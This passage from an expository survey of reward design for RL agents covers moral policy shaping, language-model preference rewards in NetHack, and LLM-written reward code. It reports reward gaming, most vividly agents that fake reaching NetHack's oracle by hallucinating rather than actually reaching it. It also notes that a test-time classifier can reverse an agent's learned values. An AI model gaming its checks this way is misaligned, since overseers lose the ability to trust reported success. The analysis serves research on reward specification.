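| Policy shaping, classifier | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Policy shaping, classifier's raw scores | 2.42 | 3.08% |
| Reward penalty, oracle | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| Policy shaping, oracle | 0.13 | 3.52% |
| Human expert | 14.12 | 100% |

Policy shaping with the classifier reduced immorality by 39%, from 3.13 to 1.90. The paper's text gives 64%, which is the drop of 1.23 divided by the lower score instead of the original one. Immorality fell in 22 games and rose in three. Two games, *Moonmist* and *Starcross*, accounted for more than half of the average drop, and across the other 23 the reduction was about 26%.

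An independent rerun by Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, supports the overall result. They used five runs per experiment and ignored how serious each action was. Policy shaping reduced their harm score from 2.35 to 1.48 (37%), and completion barely changed.

Thresholding the classifier's scores lowered immorality from 2.42 to 1.90 and raised completion from 3.08% to 3.64%. Without a threshold, the agent subtracts 10 times the score from every command's Q-value, so small differences in score between harmless commands affect which one it chooses. For example, if two harmless commands have equal Q-values but score 0.1 and 0.3, the second loses two more points than the first, and the agent becomes about seven times as likely to choose the first. With a threshold of 0.39, neither is penalised.

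Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that the classifier improved behaviour without sacrificing performance, but there was little performance to sacrifice, since no agent completed even 4% of the games on average. Outside *Moonmist* and *Starcross*, the agents trained on the game's reward were no more immoral than the random agent, which suggests that most of the immorality did not come from chasing points. The classifier mostly prevented misdeeds that a wandering player commits by accident, which are easy to give up. The human expert's immorality score of 14.12 is a better guide to how much wrongdoing it takes to finish these games.

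### What the oracle isolates

An agent can behave badly because the evaluator misjudges its actions, or because the agent does not act on a correct judgement. The oracle separates these causes. It uses the same annotations that produce the immorality score, so it makes no mistakes by that standard, and any remaining immorality must have another cause.

With policy shaping and perfect judgements, only 0.13 remains, from scenes in which the agent had no permissible candidate. The other 1.77 of the 1.90 left with the classifier therefore comes from the classifier's errors, so better judgements could help a great deal, while a stronger ban would achieve almost nothing. The reward penalty leaves 1.26 even with perfect judgements, more than half of the 2.15 it leaves with the classifier. Improving the classifier would help, but the agent would still take some wrong actions because their reward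 outweighs the 0.5 penalty.

Policy shaping produced a lower score than reward shaping in 18 of the 25 games when both used the classifier. This does not show that policy shaping is better in general, because policy shaping almost completely blocked the actions the classifier flagged, while reward shaping only subtracted a small penalty. The gap may reflect the size of the intervention as much as where it acts. A penalty of 10 in the reward would have been a fairer comparison.

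Ammanabrolu and colleagues found the same dependence on the evaluator's quality in GALAD, a different design that intervenes before reinforcement learning begins. Delphi, a language model trained on 1.7 million moral judgements, rates the examples of play that teach a smaller model to suggest commands. The higher the probability Delphi assigns to an action being bad, the less that example counts in training, so the smaller model learns to suggest fewer harmful commands. GALAD reduced harm to 1.26 and completed 3.76% of the games, although it also learned from more examples of play than the original agent.

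They then added the other two interventions on top of GALAD, using a smaller version of Delphi as the evaluator. Policy shaping made the agent slightly worse on both measures, with harm of 1.33 and completion of 3.54%. A reward penalty was worse still, raising harm to 1.53 and cutting completion to 2.45%. Policy shaping with the oracle lowered harm to 0.45 with almost no loss in completion. An imperfect evaluator can apparently make the agent worse when the actions it chooses from are already mostly harmless.

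### Judging an action before or after it happens

The oracle has better judgement than the classifier, and it also tries out the candidate commands in the game and checks what happens. In *Ballyhoo*, a mystery set in a circus, an agent that types "go west" walks into a tent that is off limits, and the annotations count this as trespassing. The classifier reads only "I go west," so even perfect moral understanding would not let it detect the problem. It systematically misses wrongs that depend on where the agent is or what follows.

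Policy shaping requires judging an action before the agent takes it, and outside a game there is usually no way to try the action and undo it. A reward is given after the action, so the evaluator that sets it can also read the outcome. When the agent in *Ballyhoo* tries to take a blind man's glasses, the game's response says that this would be theft. An evaluator that reads this response can penalise the attempt even if it has very little ability to make moral judgements itself.

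A reward penalty also affects the choices that lead up to a bad action. Suppose an agent enters a house and two steps later can proceed only by stealing. With γ = 0.9, a penalty of 0.5 for the theft lowers the value of entering the house by 0.9² × 0.5, or about 0.4, so the agent learns to stay outside. If policy shaping lowers the Q-value only when the agent chooses an action, it may prevent the theft but still let the agent enter the house.

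Hendrycks and colleagues recognise this advantage and suggest combining the two methods. Their reward penalty could not make full use of it, because the classifier judged the short sentence about the action and not the game's reply. The penalty's weaker results are therefore weak evidence of how well a penalty would work with an evaluator that reads outcomes.

### What moral steering costs a better player

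MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that Pan and colleagues released in 2023, gives a better idea of how much penalising immoral actions reduces an agent's game performance. It contains 134 text games in which the player chooses from a list of actions, and agents get much further than in Jiminy Cricket. Labels on each scene record 13 kinds of ethical violation, such as deception and killing, as well as power-seeking and harm to other characters' well-being.

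Pan and colleagues trained an agent with a version of the same policy shaping. During training, classifiers predict whether each action is immoral, harmful to others' well-being or power-seeking, and the program subtracts a penalty from the Q-values of the actions they flag. This requires training the agent again for every game and every change in the moral standard.

Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, proposed to intervene only after training. They first train an agent on game points alone. When it plays, a classifier for one kind of violation gives each available action a probability, with lower probabilities for actions that look like violations. The program mixes this with the agent's own probabilities:

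π(a) = (1 − α) P_agent(a) + α P_classifier(a)

The weight α runs from 0, where the agent alone decides, to 1, where the classifier alone decides. Suppose the agent would attack a guard with probability 0.9 and walk away with probability 0.1, and the classifier gives these actions probabilities of 0.05 and 0.95. At α = 0.5, the agent attacks with probability 0.475. This changes the agent's behaviour much less than subtracting 10 from a Q-value, because a violation the agent strongly prefers keeps at least half of its original probability at this setting.

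Mujtaba and colleagues tested the method on ten games. In the table, points are a percentage of those available, and violations are relative to those of an agent that chooses actions at random.

| Agent | Game points | Violations (random = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.98 | 100 |
| Trained on game points only | 29.67 | 162 |
| Trained with a penalty on Q-values | 27.65 | 106 |
| Test-time shaping, α = 0.2 | 19.2 | 106 |
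| Test-time shaping, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 |
| Test-time shaping, α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 |

They claim "superior alignment" over the earlier method. On violations alone, the claim is correct by a small margin for α = 0.5 and above. But at α = 0.5 the agent commits as many violations as the random agent and scores less than four points more. At α = 1 it commits 5% fewer violations than the random agent, but its training gives it no gain in game score. The fairest comparison is at α = 0.2, where the two methods produce almost the same number of violations, 106.0 and 105.7. On these totals the older method, training with the penalty, is clearly better, scoring 27.65 points compared with 19.2 for test-time shaping.

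Much of the improvement over the plain agent may not come from moral steering. Mujtaba and colleagues also reversed the method, so that the classifiers favoured violations. At α = 0.2, this agent scored 19.3 points and 107.8 for violations, almost the same as the agent steered towards good behaviour. Both agents' violation scores were far below the plain agent's 162. Mixing in the classifiers' choices seems to disrupt what the agent had learned to do for points, including the violations, whichever behaviour the classifiers favour.

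The formula suggests why. In most scenes, no available action involves killing, so a good classifier for killing gives all the actions similar scores and therefore similar probabilities. With a weight of 0.2, one choice in five in these scenes is then close to random. Subtracting a penalty from flagged actions does not affect these scenes. The classifiers also raise many false alarms. They catch about 90% of violations on average, but violations are rare, and the reported scores for killing imply that only about one in nine flagged actions was a killing. Mujtaba and colleagues consider false alarms the lesser risk because they make the agent more cautious, but false alarms also steer it away from harmless actions that would have earned points.

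Test-time shaping does better when the aim is to reduce one particular kind of violation. The totals in the table are averages over ten agents, each steered away from one kind, and they include each agent's violations of the other nine kinds. At α = 0.5, the agent steered away from deception scored 79 for deception, compared with 98 for the agent trained with the penalty. For intending harm, the corresponding scores were 75 and 114. The direction of steering has a large effect on the targeted kind of violation. At α = 0.8, deception was 71 when the classifier discouraged it and 159 when the classifier encouraged it. Test-time shaping is a reasonable choice for someone who cares about one kind of violation and can accept the lost points.

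Such an agent may commit other kinds of violation instead. In these games, deception and spying tended to rise as killing and physical harm fell. Mujtaba and colleagues suggest that the games often offer a milder wrong as an alternative to a serious one, so an agent that avoids killing somebody may end up lying to them.

The paper also included an oracle that chose actions from the true labels and ignored the game's reward. It scored 13.1 points and 82 for violations, which gives a rough limit on how far violations can fall. Unlike the oracle in Jiminy Cricket, it does not show how the mixed agent would perform if the classifier made no mistakes.

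Test-time shaping is attractive mainly because an operator can change the standard, in either direction, without retraining the agent. When Mujtaba and colleagues applied the reversed method to the agent that had trained with the penalty, deception rose from 98 to 162 at α = 0.8, above the plain agent's 142. They present this as a way to correct an agent that has learned the wrong values. It also means that good behaviour learned in training offers little protection against whoever controls the classifier at test time.

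### Whose morality

The Jiminy Cricket classifier learned from the judgements of English speakers in the United States, Canada and Great Britain. Paid online workers wrote the short scenarios, and other workers relabelled them so that the researchers could discard those with low agreement. The longer scenarios came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers kept only posts with at least 100 votes and 95% agreement, and avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing. Indian annotators matched 93.9% of the labels for everyday morality. In the ETHICS paper, Hendrycks and colleagues take this as a sign of some disagreement between cultures and concede that the dataset should cover the values of more communities.

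The annotations in the games reflect the judgements of the students who wrote them. The students marked an action if it was morally significant under any of several ethical traditions, including utilitarianism, virtue ethics and theories of duty. They judged each action in isolation, so breaking into a house counts as bad whatever the reason. When two annotators independently labelled 42 scenarios, they agreed on the exact label 95% of the time.

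Outsiders agreed with the labels much less. Ammanabrolu and colleagues showed workers 210 annotated situations, each with the 15 turns that led up to it. The workers matched the annotation on whether the action was good or bad 67% of the time, and matched the full label, including target and severity, 24% of the time. They agreed with one another on good or bad in 83% of comparisons, so disagreement among the workers does not explain the whole gap. Some of it probably comes from the context, which the students had deliberately ignored. The oracle's near-perfect score of 0.13 therefore measures how closely it follows labels that other people often disagree with.

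Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that moral norms change over time and differ between cultures. They describe their labels as a first look at how agents behave and strongly discourage using them in deployed systems. Ammanabrolu and colleagues concede that the games, the annotations and Delphi's training data lean heavily towards Western norms.

Mujtaba and colleagues criticise earlier methods for relying on a rigid set of ethical norms. Their method lets an operator choose which violations to discourage and how strongly, but MACHIAVELLI's labels still define each violation. Under those labels, a white lie counts as deception even if it spares somebody's feelings.

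## Language-model preferences as the reward in NetHack

A large language model can apply a standard given in a sentence or a handful of examples, whereas a moral classifier can only apply one that people have already labelled in thousands of examples. A user can therefore describe the behaviour they want and have the language model score it. The model's answers can then serve as the agent's entire reward.

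### Yes or no as the reward

*Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023) tested the simplest version of this idea. The user writes a prompt that describes the desired behaviour or gives examples of it. After an episode, a program turns what happened into text, adds it to the prompt and asks GPT-3 whether the agent behaved as the user wanted. The agent receives a reward of 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no".

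The experiments used three kinds of task. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the agent accepts or rejects the offer. If the agent rejects it, both get nothing, but some users would still want it to reject anything below, say, 30%. In four two-player games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent had to find an outcome that met a named criterion, such as equal rewards. In DealOrNoDeal, it negotiated over books, hats and balls in one of four styles: versatile, push-over, competitive or stubborn. GPT-3 received three example negotiations for each style, with answers and short explanations but no definition. The researchers had exact definitions (a stubborn negotiator keeps repeating the same proposal) but used them only to check the results.

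For the Ultimatum Game and the negotiations, they compared GPT-3 with a small network trained on the same labelled examples. For the two-player games, which had no examples, they compared GPT-3 with and without the criterion in its prompt.

| Task | Correct rewards: comparison | Correct rewards: GPT-3 | Agent accuracy: comparison | Agent accuracy: GPT-3 | Agent accuracy: true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
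| Ultimatum Game | 67% | 91% | 67% | 90% | 100% |
| Two-player games | 19% | 61% | 54% | 88% | 100% |
| Negotiation | 50% | 90% | 33% | 80% | 84% |

GPT-3's main advantage over the trained network was that it needed less data. With ten examples of the Ultimatum Game, the network did about as well as GPT-3. With one example, GPT-3 stayed accurate only if the example came with an explanation. In the negotiations, the network would have needed hundreds more labelled examples to match GPT-3.

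In the two-player games, the agents did much better than their rewards because an agent needs to find only one acceptable outcome, while GPT-3 counted as correct only if it identified the outcomes without a single mistake. The opposite happened with the versatile style, where the network was about as accurate as GPT-3 but answered "no" 96% of the time, and its agent did not learn the style. If 70% of negotiations are unversatile, as they were on average here, an evaluator that always answers "no" is right 70% of the time. But it rejects every versatile negotiation, so J = 1 − 0 − 1 = 0 and the agent has nothing to learn from.

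Kwon and colleagues also let ten people choose a style or make up their own, such as "polite", and then pick and explain three examples of it. The users rated the resulting agents 3.72 out of 5 for matching their style, compared with 1.56 for agents trained on the same examples with the answers reversed. This is encouraging, although an agent trained to do the opposite is a weak baseline.

### How Motif turns game messages into a reward

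Asking a language model one question per episode is practical when episodes are short, but games of NetHack are much longer. In this dungeon game, first released in 1987, the player explores randomly generated levels, fights monsters and tries to bring an amulet back from the bottom of the dungeon. Winning takes tens of thousands of steps or more, and training can take billions, far too many to show each one to a language model.

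Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, solved this much as Christiano and colleagues had for human trainers. A language model compares a small sample of events, and a reward model trained on those comparisons then scores everything the agent does.

Motif first collects descriptions of events. NetHack prints a short message on 10 to 20% of its screens, such as "The door opens." or "You kill the newt!", and Motif uses these messages as captions. The researchers trained ordinary agents on the game score for a billion steps and drew 500,000 pairs of observations from episodes saved during training.

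Next, the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, a language model from Meta, compares the two messages in each pair. The prompt contains instructions to recall the goal of NetHack, analyse both messages and choose the first, the second or neither. It also includes a hint to prefer agents that maximise the score, for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going down the stairs.

In one example, Llama 2 compares "There is a staircase up here. You see here an orcish helm." with "It's solid stone." It prefers the first because the staircase might lead deeper into the dungeon and the helm could help in combat. The choice is reasonable, but the first reason is wrong because this staircase leads up.

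The third step fits the reward model to these choices. Let A be the staircase message and B the stone message. The *Bradley–Terry model*, the comparison formula that Christiano and colleagues used, turns the difference between the scores of A and B into a probability, P(A preferred to B). Motif applies the formula to single observations instead of clips.

Training minimises a *loss*, a number that measures how badly the scores fit the choices. For one pair, the loss is

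- −log P(A preferred to B) if the language model chose A
- −½ [log P(A preferred to B) + log P(B preferred to A)] if it chose neither.

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 0.5 and B a score of 0. The formula gives A a 62% chance of being preferred. Llama 2 chose A, so the loss is −log 0.62, or 0.47. Training raises A's score and lowers B's, and the gradient for each score has a magnitude of 1 − 0.62 = 0.38, the probability still given to B. Once the gap between the scores reaches 2, A's chance is 88%, the loss is 0.13 and the gradient's magnitude is 0.12. If Llama 2 had chosen neither, the loss at a gap of 0.5 would be 0.72, and training would bring the scores closer together until they were equal, where the loss has its minimum of 0.69.

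Finally, the agent trains on the scores. The program first rescales them to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. If r is the rescaled score of a message and N is the number of times it has appeared in the current episode, the agent receives

r / N³ if r is at or above the median, and 0 otherwise.

A message with a score of 1.5 therefore gives a reward of 1.5 the first time, 0.19 the second time and 0.06 the third time. The total stays below 1.81 over any number of repeats. This limits loops such as repeatedly picking up and dropping a key, but it does not make the reward potential-based. The agent keeps the reward it collects, so the language model's preferences can change which policy is best.

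The division by N³ was essential. Without it, agents got stuck trying to use armour and weapons. The language model encouraged this because these items normally help a player, but the agents had no actions for using them, and the language model had no information about which actions were available.

The median cut-off reduces noise and still lets the reward encourage good play, but it leaves almost no way to punish bad play, because every message in the bottom half gets a reward of zero. Messages about kicking the player's kitten were among the lowest-ranked, yet they get the same reward as a message just below the median.

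### Beating the score without training on it

Agents trained only on Motif's reward achieved a higher game score than agents trained on the score itself, and agents trained on both did better still. The agents that had supplied the messages sometimes scored only half as much as the Motif agents. Combining the rewards worked best when their weights were similar. When the weight on the game score was large enough, performance fell to that of an agent trained on the score alone.

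The agents' styles of play help explain this. An agent trained on the score hurries down the dungeon because new levels and the gold in them bring quick points, but it then meets monsters it is too weak to fight. Agents trained on Motif's reward killed more monsters, gained more experience and lived longer. Agents trained on both rewards used these skills to go deeper, but died somewhat sooner.

Motif also rewards the agent earlier than the game score does. Its reward model gives high scores to opening doors and finding hidden passages, which earn no points themselves but often lead to things that earn them. The agent doesn't have to discover this connection through thousands of games.

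Agents trained on Motif's reward alone also killed the player's pet less often. Agents trained on the score killed it in 99.4% of games, because killing it earns points and stops it from taking kills that would have earned the agent points. With Motif's reward alone, the figure was 33.4%, with a large spread between runs. Since the cut-off removes nearly all punishment, these agents probably killed the pet less often because they lacked the score's incentive to kill it.

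In two tasks with very rare rewards, the agent received 50 points for reaching the third or fourth level of the dungeon. Agents with only the task's reward never succeeded, and neither did agents with RND, the bonus for unfamiliar states. Motif made significant progress on both tasks with its own reward alone, and more with the task's reward added. On an easier task, reaching the second level, Motif learned faster than RND but ended with a lower success rate.

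Motif uses the game score indirectly, so the claim that it outperforms training on the score without using it needs some qualification. The prompt mentions the score and lists ways to raise it, and the messages came from agents trained on the score. Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024), in *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*, object that collecting such data often requires a reward that an agent can already learn from, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

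Klissarov and colleagues ran two tests that partly answer this. Motif still performed well without the hint in the prompt, though the hint helped significantly. Its performance also dropped little when they discarded all pairs involving an episode with a score above 700, which left about 100,000 pairs. Performance collapsed only when a few tens of thousands remained. The method needs enough variety in the messages but not expert play.

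### What the prompt and the model change

Changing the prompt can change how an agent plays without any new human labels. Klissarov and colleagues compared three prompts, each favouring a different behaviour, with a prompt that contained no hint. The prompt favouring gold led agents to collect 106% more of it, the one favouring combat led to 150% more kills, and the one favouring going down the stairs led to only 17% more descents.

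With the combat prompt, the reward model also ranked a message about attacking the player's own dog much higher than before, which reversed one of the more appealing results. The prompt asked for combat and made no exception for the pet, so the evaluator applied the instruction more broadly than most people would have intended.

Larger versions of Llama 2 produced better agents, with the success rate on the third-level task rising from the 7-billion-parameter model to the 13-billion and 70-billion ones. A year later, Zheng and colleagues repeated the comparison with Llama 3.1 on two other tasks and found no significant difference between 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The smaller Llama 3.1 model was apparently good enough to judge these messages.

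Better knowledge of the game does not remove every error. The reward model had a general bias towards longer messages, even though message length has nothing to do with good play. A small change in the prompt's wording could also have a large effect. Klissarov and colleagues wrote a second prompt with almost the same meaning, which used "messages" instead of "descriptions" and asked the language model to comment on uncertainty. The new prompt made no significant difference on the score task but led to completely different behaviour on a task called *oracle*.

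### The hallucinated oracle

The oracle is a character who lives below the fifth level of the dungeon. The agent receives a reward of 50 for standing next to the oracle. No earlier method had made meaningful progress on this task without human demonstrations. Agents trained with a combination of Motif's reward and the task's reward succeeded about 30% of the time.

When Klissarov and colleagues watched the agents play, they found that these agents almost never left the first level. They had learned to do the following:

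1. Survive, often for thousands of steps, until a monster called a yellow mold appears.
2. Kill it and eat its corpse, which makes the player hallucinate, so that monsters look like other characters.
3. Approach another monster without attacking it, and stay alive until it happens to look like the oracle.

The program that awards the 50 points checks only whether the character displayed next to the agent is the oracle, not whether the agent is hallucinating, so it counts the task as complete.

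Klissarov and colleagues use the term *misalignment by composition* for this problem, in which rewards that lead to acceptable behaviour separately lead to unwanted behaviour together. Agents trained on the task's reward alone never found the trick, and those trained on Motif's reward alone played fairly ordinarily. With both, the agent learned to survive and fight from Motif's reward, and learned from the task's reward to use those skills to fake the goal. The researchers suspected that the same could happen with chat models, which developers may also train on a combination of signals.

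The language model could not have detected this, because it compared pairs of isolated messages before training began, and its prompt did not mention the oracle. It also had no access to the map, the dungeon level or the status line, which shows when the player is hallucinating. The reward model gave some of its highest scores to messages that offer a corpse to eat, probably because food is useful in NetHack. These scores may have encouraged the agents to try eating the yellow mold, but the experiment did not test this.

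Even if the language model had seen the hallucination, that might not have been enough to stop the agent from using the trick. The task's reward of 50 had a weight of 10 and Motif's reward had a weight of 0.1, so reaching the oracle added 500, while a new message with a score of 2 added 0.2. The language model could lead the agent towards the trick, but once the agent had found it, a low score for a message about hallucinating would hardly have mattered. The median cut-off would have turned that low score into zero anyway.

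It is debatable whether the two rewards were harmless on their own. The task's check was flawed from the start, and an agent trained on it alone avoided the trick only because it learned nothing useful. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the episode, reports the speculation that Motif's reward made the agent better at exploring, so it reached rarer parts of the game. On that view, any sufficiently capable agent could have found the flaw.

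With the same flawed check but the reworded prompt, the agents learned to go down the dungeon and find the real oracle. A flaw in one reward can therefore go unnoticed or cause harm depending on details of the other, and a reader could not have predicted which from the two prompts.

Once the researchers knew about the trick, it was simple to fix. They changed the task so that success counts only when the agent is not hallucinating, and Motif still solved it, though less often. The success rate alone had not revealed the trick, because it was based on the same check that the agents were exploiting.

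### Asking the language model during training

Motif's reward model never changes once the agent starts training, so it cannot learn from situations that only the new agent reaches. ONI, a system built by Zheng and colleagues, does not need a separate dataset. While the agent plays, ONI sends the newest game messages to Llama 3.1, which runs on a second computer, and updates the reward as the answers arrive. Over two billion steps, the language model labelled about 810,000 messages, or roughly 0.04% of what the agent saw.

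The researchers tried three ways of using the language model's answers. The first stores a "helpful" or "unhelpful" label for each message and gives a reward of 1 when the agent sees a helpful one again. The second trains a classifier on these labels so that it can label new messages too. The third compares pairs of messages, as Motif does. The classifier matched Motif on the score task and on reaching the third and fourth levels, but not on the oracle task. Since the researchers kept the original oracle check, a higher success rate on that task does not necessarily mean better play.

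Comparing pairs did not work significantly better than the classifier. This is a little surprising, since *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), a survey of how agents learn reusable skills, argues that preferences distinguish value more finely than direct judgments do. A yes-or-no label gives the same reward for a few coins as for a rare treasure. Zheng and colleagues suggest that they found no advantage because their tasks cover only the very beginning of NetHack, where the same few messages keep appearing.

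A much simpler method, without a language model, also came close to Motif on these tasks. It rewards messages whose words resemble those of the goal and divides the reward by the same N³. Without that division, it failed completely. Some of Motif's success may therefore come from rewarding a variety of messages with the right keywords. But when Klissarov and colleagues gave every message the same reward, the result was not competitive with Motif, so variety alone is not enough.

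The language model makes more difference when the goal contains a prohibition. Both methods were tested on two goals: collecting gold without fighting, and fighting without collecting gold. The word-matching method produced two agents that behaved almost identically, while ONI produced one that concentrated on gold and one that concentrated on combat.

In *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2024) tried to replace the division by N³ with an instruction. They showed the language model pairs of event sequences instead of pairs of single events and asked it to avoid repetitive sequences. This worked about as well as counting, but only when the model made its comparisons during training and the reward took past events into account. Performance collapsed when the comparisons were collected beforehand, probably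 because the agent's behaviour kept changing. Christiano and colleagues had the same problem in Pong when people made all their comparisons at the start.

The same paper tested preferences outside NetHack, on web tasks, the word game Wordle and simulated robot arms. Of the four kinds of language-model reward it compared, only preferences worked in all of these settings. Asking the model for a number did nearly as well on the short web tasks but much worse in NetHack. The success of rewards written as code depended heavily on whether the program had access to named quantities, such as an object's position. In a separate check, agents trained on preferences performed about as well as those trained on rewards designed by people.

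Agents trained on the preferences also outperformed GPT-4o choosing actions directly, except on the web tasks, where GPT-4o matched them. This was despite the preferences coming from smaller, open models. The language models were poor at predicting what an action would do, but that ability matters less for judging a result than for achieving it. Judging still depends on interpreting the scene correctly. On one robot task, the agent succeeded only 15% of the time when its preferences came from a vision-language model that described the scenes badly. Training that model further on about 100 captioned images significantly improved the agent's results.

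These comparisons used models from 2024, and stronger ones may judge or play differently. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026), which studies skills written as code for language agents, still uses changes in the NetHack score as the training reward, but its main measure of success is based on how far human players get.

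## Reward functions written as code by a language model

A language model can also write the reward function as a short program. No model then scores individual actions during training, and anyone who reads code can inspect the reward function, unlike Motif's, which consisted of a network's weights.

People find reward functions hard to write well. In a survey cited in *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they design rewards by trial and error, a process Eureka automates, and 89% said their designs could be better.

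### How Eureka searches for a reward function

Eureka needs a short description of the task, the simulator's source code and a task metric, which is a formula that scores a trained agent. For a humanoid robot that should run as fast as possible, the metric is the distance it gains at each step. For a robot arm in front of a cabinet, the metric is 1 if the cabinet is open beyond a set point and 0 otherwise. A metric of that kind is easy to write but hard to learn from. The search then runs as follows:

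1. GPT-4 receives the task description and the part of the source code that defines the variables, without any existing reward code.
2. It writes 16 reward functions independently of one another. Some do not run, but in every environment at least one of the first 16 did.
3. The program trains a new agent on each working function and scores the agents with the task metric.
4. It keeps the function with the best score and turns its training record into text, listing the metric and each component of the reward at regular intervals.
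5. GPT-4 reads that function and its record, then writes 16 new versions.

After five rounds, Eureka returns the highest-scoring function. For each task, Ma and colleagues ran the whole search five times, generating up to 400 functions.

An invented example shows what a revision can look like. A robot arm has a fixed time to pull open a drawer, and the model's first attempt is:

```python
def reward(hand, handle, drawer_open):
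    reach = -distance(hand, handle)   # metres
    pull = drawer_open                # metres
    return reach + pull
```

Suppose the record shows that `reach` rose from −0.60 to almost zero, `pull` stayed at zero and no attempt succeeded. The agent has learned to rest its hand on the handle. Pulling the drawer out by one centimetre would earn 0.01, but if the hand slipped two centimetres in the process, the agent would lose 0.02. The model might respond with:

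```python
def reward(hand, handle, drawer_open):
    reach = exp(-10 * distance(hand, handle))   # between 0 and 1
    pull = 20 * drawer_open
    return reach + pull
```

The same pull now gets a reward of 0.20 and the same slip a penalty of 0.18, so pulling is worth the risk. Eureka's prompt encourages this kind of repair. It has instructions to rescale, rewrite or drop a component whose value hardly changes, and to start again if success stays near zero.

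On nine of the tasks, Eureka's scores fell by 28.6% on average when the training record given to GPT-4 contained only the metric and not the separate reward components. Two rounds of 16 reward functions also did better than 32 first attempts, so Eureka gains from revision as well as from the number of tries.

### How the functions compare with human ones

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot, comparing its rewards with those written by the researchers who had designed the tasks. According to the abstract, Eureka's rewards outperformed the human-written ones on 83% of tasks, with an average improvement of 52%.

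Both figures need some explanation. In the results, Eureka is better than or level with the human reward on all nine tasks in one group and on 15 of 20 in the other. That makes 24 of 29, or 83%, so the figure may include some ties. The 52% comes from a normalised score:

score = (Eureka − Sparse) / |Human − Sparse|

Each name stands for the metric an agent reaches when it trains on that reward, and "Sparse" means training on the metric itself. If the agents reach 5, 4 and 2 for Eureka, Human and Sparse, the score is 1.5, an improvement of 50%. But if the human reward only gets the agent to 2.1, the same Eureka result scores 30. One function for the cabinet task scored 11.98. To limit such outliers, Ma and colleagues clipped each task's score to between 0 and 3 before averaging.

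Eureka has an advantage in the comparison because its search picks the best of up to 400 functions using the same metric that later measures its success. A person with 400 training runs would probably improve their function too. The human rewards also have an advantage, because the learning algorithm used settings tuned for them.

Eureka can also improve a reward function that a person has written. On every task tried, starting the search from a human-written function produced a better one than either the person or Eureka alone had. For two robot hands pouring from a kettle, a single round raised success from 11% to 91%. Ma and colleagues suggest that people usually know which variables matter but are less good at combining them into a reward.

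An older system, L2R, lets the model choose only from ready-made reward terms, such as one for bringing two objects closer together. A person can check such a reward quickly, because only the choice of terms changes from task to task. However, L2R fell far behind on the complex tasks. One of its functions for the kettle task succeeded 7% of the time, even though Ma and colleagues had modelled its terms on the human reward.

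### When the metric is wrong

In Eureka, a person writes the metric used to judge results, and the program applies the language model's reward function at every step. Nothing else in the search checks the result, so problems that the metric doesn't measure go undetected.

The metric even overrides the task description. Ma and colleagues took their task descriptions from a public benchmark, and some of the descriptions contradict the metrics. In the description of *DoorOpenInward*, an open door is "to be closed", but the metric counts a success when the distance between the door handles is above 0.5. The two closing tasks have the opposite mismatch. A reward function that follows such a description scores zero and is discarded. Here the metric probably corrects a badly written description, but a wrong metric would override a good description in the same way.

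Searching over more reward functions makes a flaw in the metric more dangerous. Suppose the metric for the drawer measures only how far it is open, and one reward function in 100 leads the arm to wrench the drawer out and get the top score. The search will select such a function whenever one appears. A designer who writes a single function has a 1% chance of writing one. Among 80 functions, the chance that at least one appears is 1 − 0.99⁸⁰, or 55%, and among 400 it is 98%. These numbers are only illustrative, because Eureka's later functions build on earlier ones and so are not independent.

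A more ambiguous case comes from Text2Reward, a similar system. One of its reward functions for opening a door beat the expert's because it left out the final stage, in which the robot steadies the door. Xie, Zhao and colleagues explain in *Text2Reward* (2023) that this made the task easier to learn and that the robot finished it in a slightly different way. Whether that is an improvement depends on why the experts wanted the door steady, which can't be determined from a success rate.

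### Comments from people who watch the agent

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a metric may not match what people want. In a separate experiment, they replaced the metric and the training record with a person's comments and had GPT-4 write one reward function per round for the running humanoid.

At first the robot moved forward in squat jumps, so the person asked for running. GPT-4 added rewards for alternating the legs and keeping the torso upright, and the robot walked like a duck. GPT-4 then added a penalty for a low torso, and the robot hopped on one foot. After the fourth version, the person pointed out that this penalty had disappeared from the reward function and asked for it back.

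Ma and colleagues then showed 20 students videos of the final robot and of the one trained on the best function from the ordinary search. A large majority preferred the robot trained with comments, even though it was somewhat slower. The ordinary search had used speed as its metric, and these viewers cared less about speed than about a stable gait. The test covered only one behaviour and a small group, but it is direct evidence that a robot can score highly on a reasonable metric without behaving as people want.

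Text2Reward makes such comments part of its normal procedure. GPT-4 writes a reward function from an instruction, a compact description of the environment as Python classes and, optionally, one example of a good reward function for a similar task. The program then runs the code and returns any error messages to GPT-4, a step that cut the share of faulty functions from 10% to nearly zero. An agent trains on the function, a user watches videos of the agent, and GPT-4 revises the function in response to the user's comments. Text2Reward does not search over many candidate functions.

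Even without comments, these functions matched or beat expert-written ones on 13 of 17 robot manipulation tasks. On six movement tasks that had no expert reward, such as a backflip by a one-legged robot, agents succeeded in 94 to 100% of attempts. Xie and colleagues judged success themselves from 100 recordings per task.

On a cube-stacking task, two rounds of comments raised the success rate from zero to almost 100% when GPT-4 had started with an example function, but the gains were smaller without one. Comments also resolved an ambiguous instruction. A four-legged robot told to lie down did so the wrong way up, and one sentence about its torso corrected this.

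The user in these tests saw only the videos and the learning curve, which suits people who cannot program. But Xie and colleagues gave the comments themselves, so their results show what well-informed comments can do. Comments from ordinary users may help less.

### What a reader of the code can catch

The main advantage of code over a reward model is that people can read it and notice what is missing, which they can't do by looking at a model's weights. The humanoid's reward, for example, lacked a torso penalty. A video would hardly have revealed this, so somebody had to notice it in the function or in GPT-4's summary of it. The reading is also manageable, since one search produces at most 80 short functions, compared with the 500,000 pairs of messages that Motif used.

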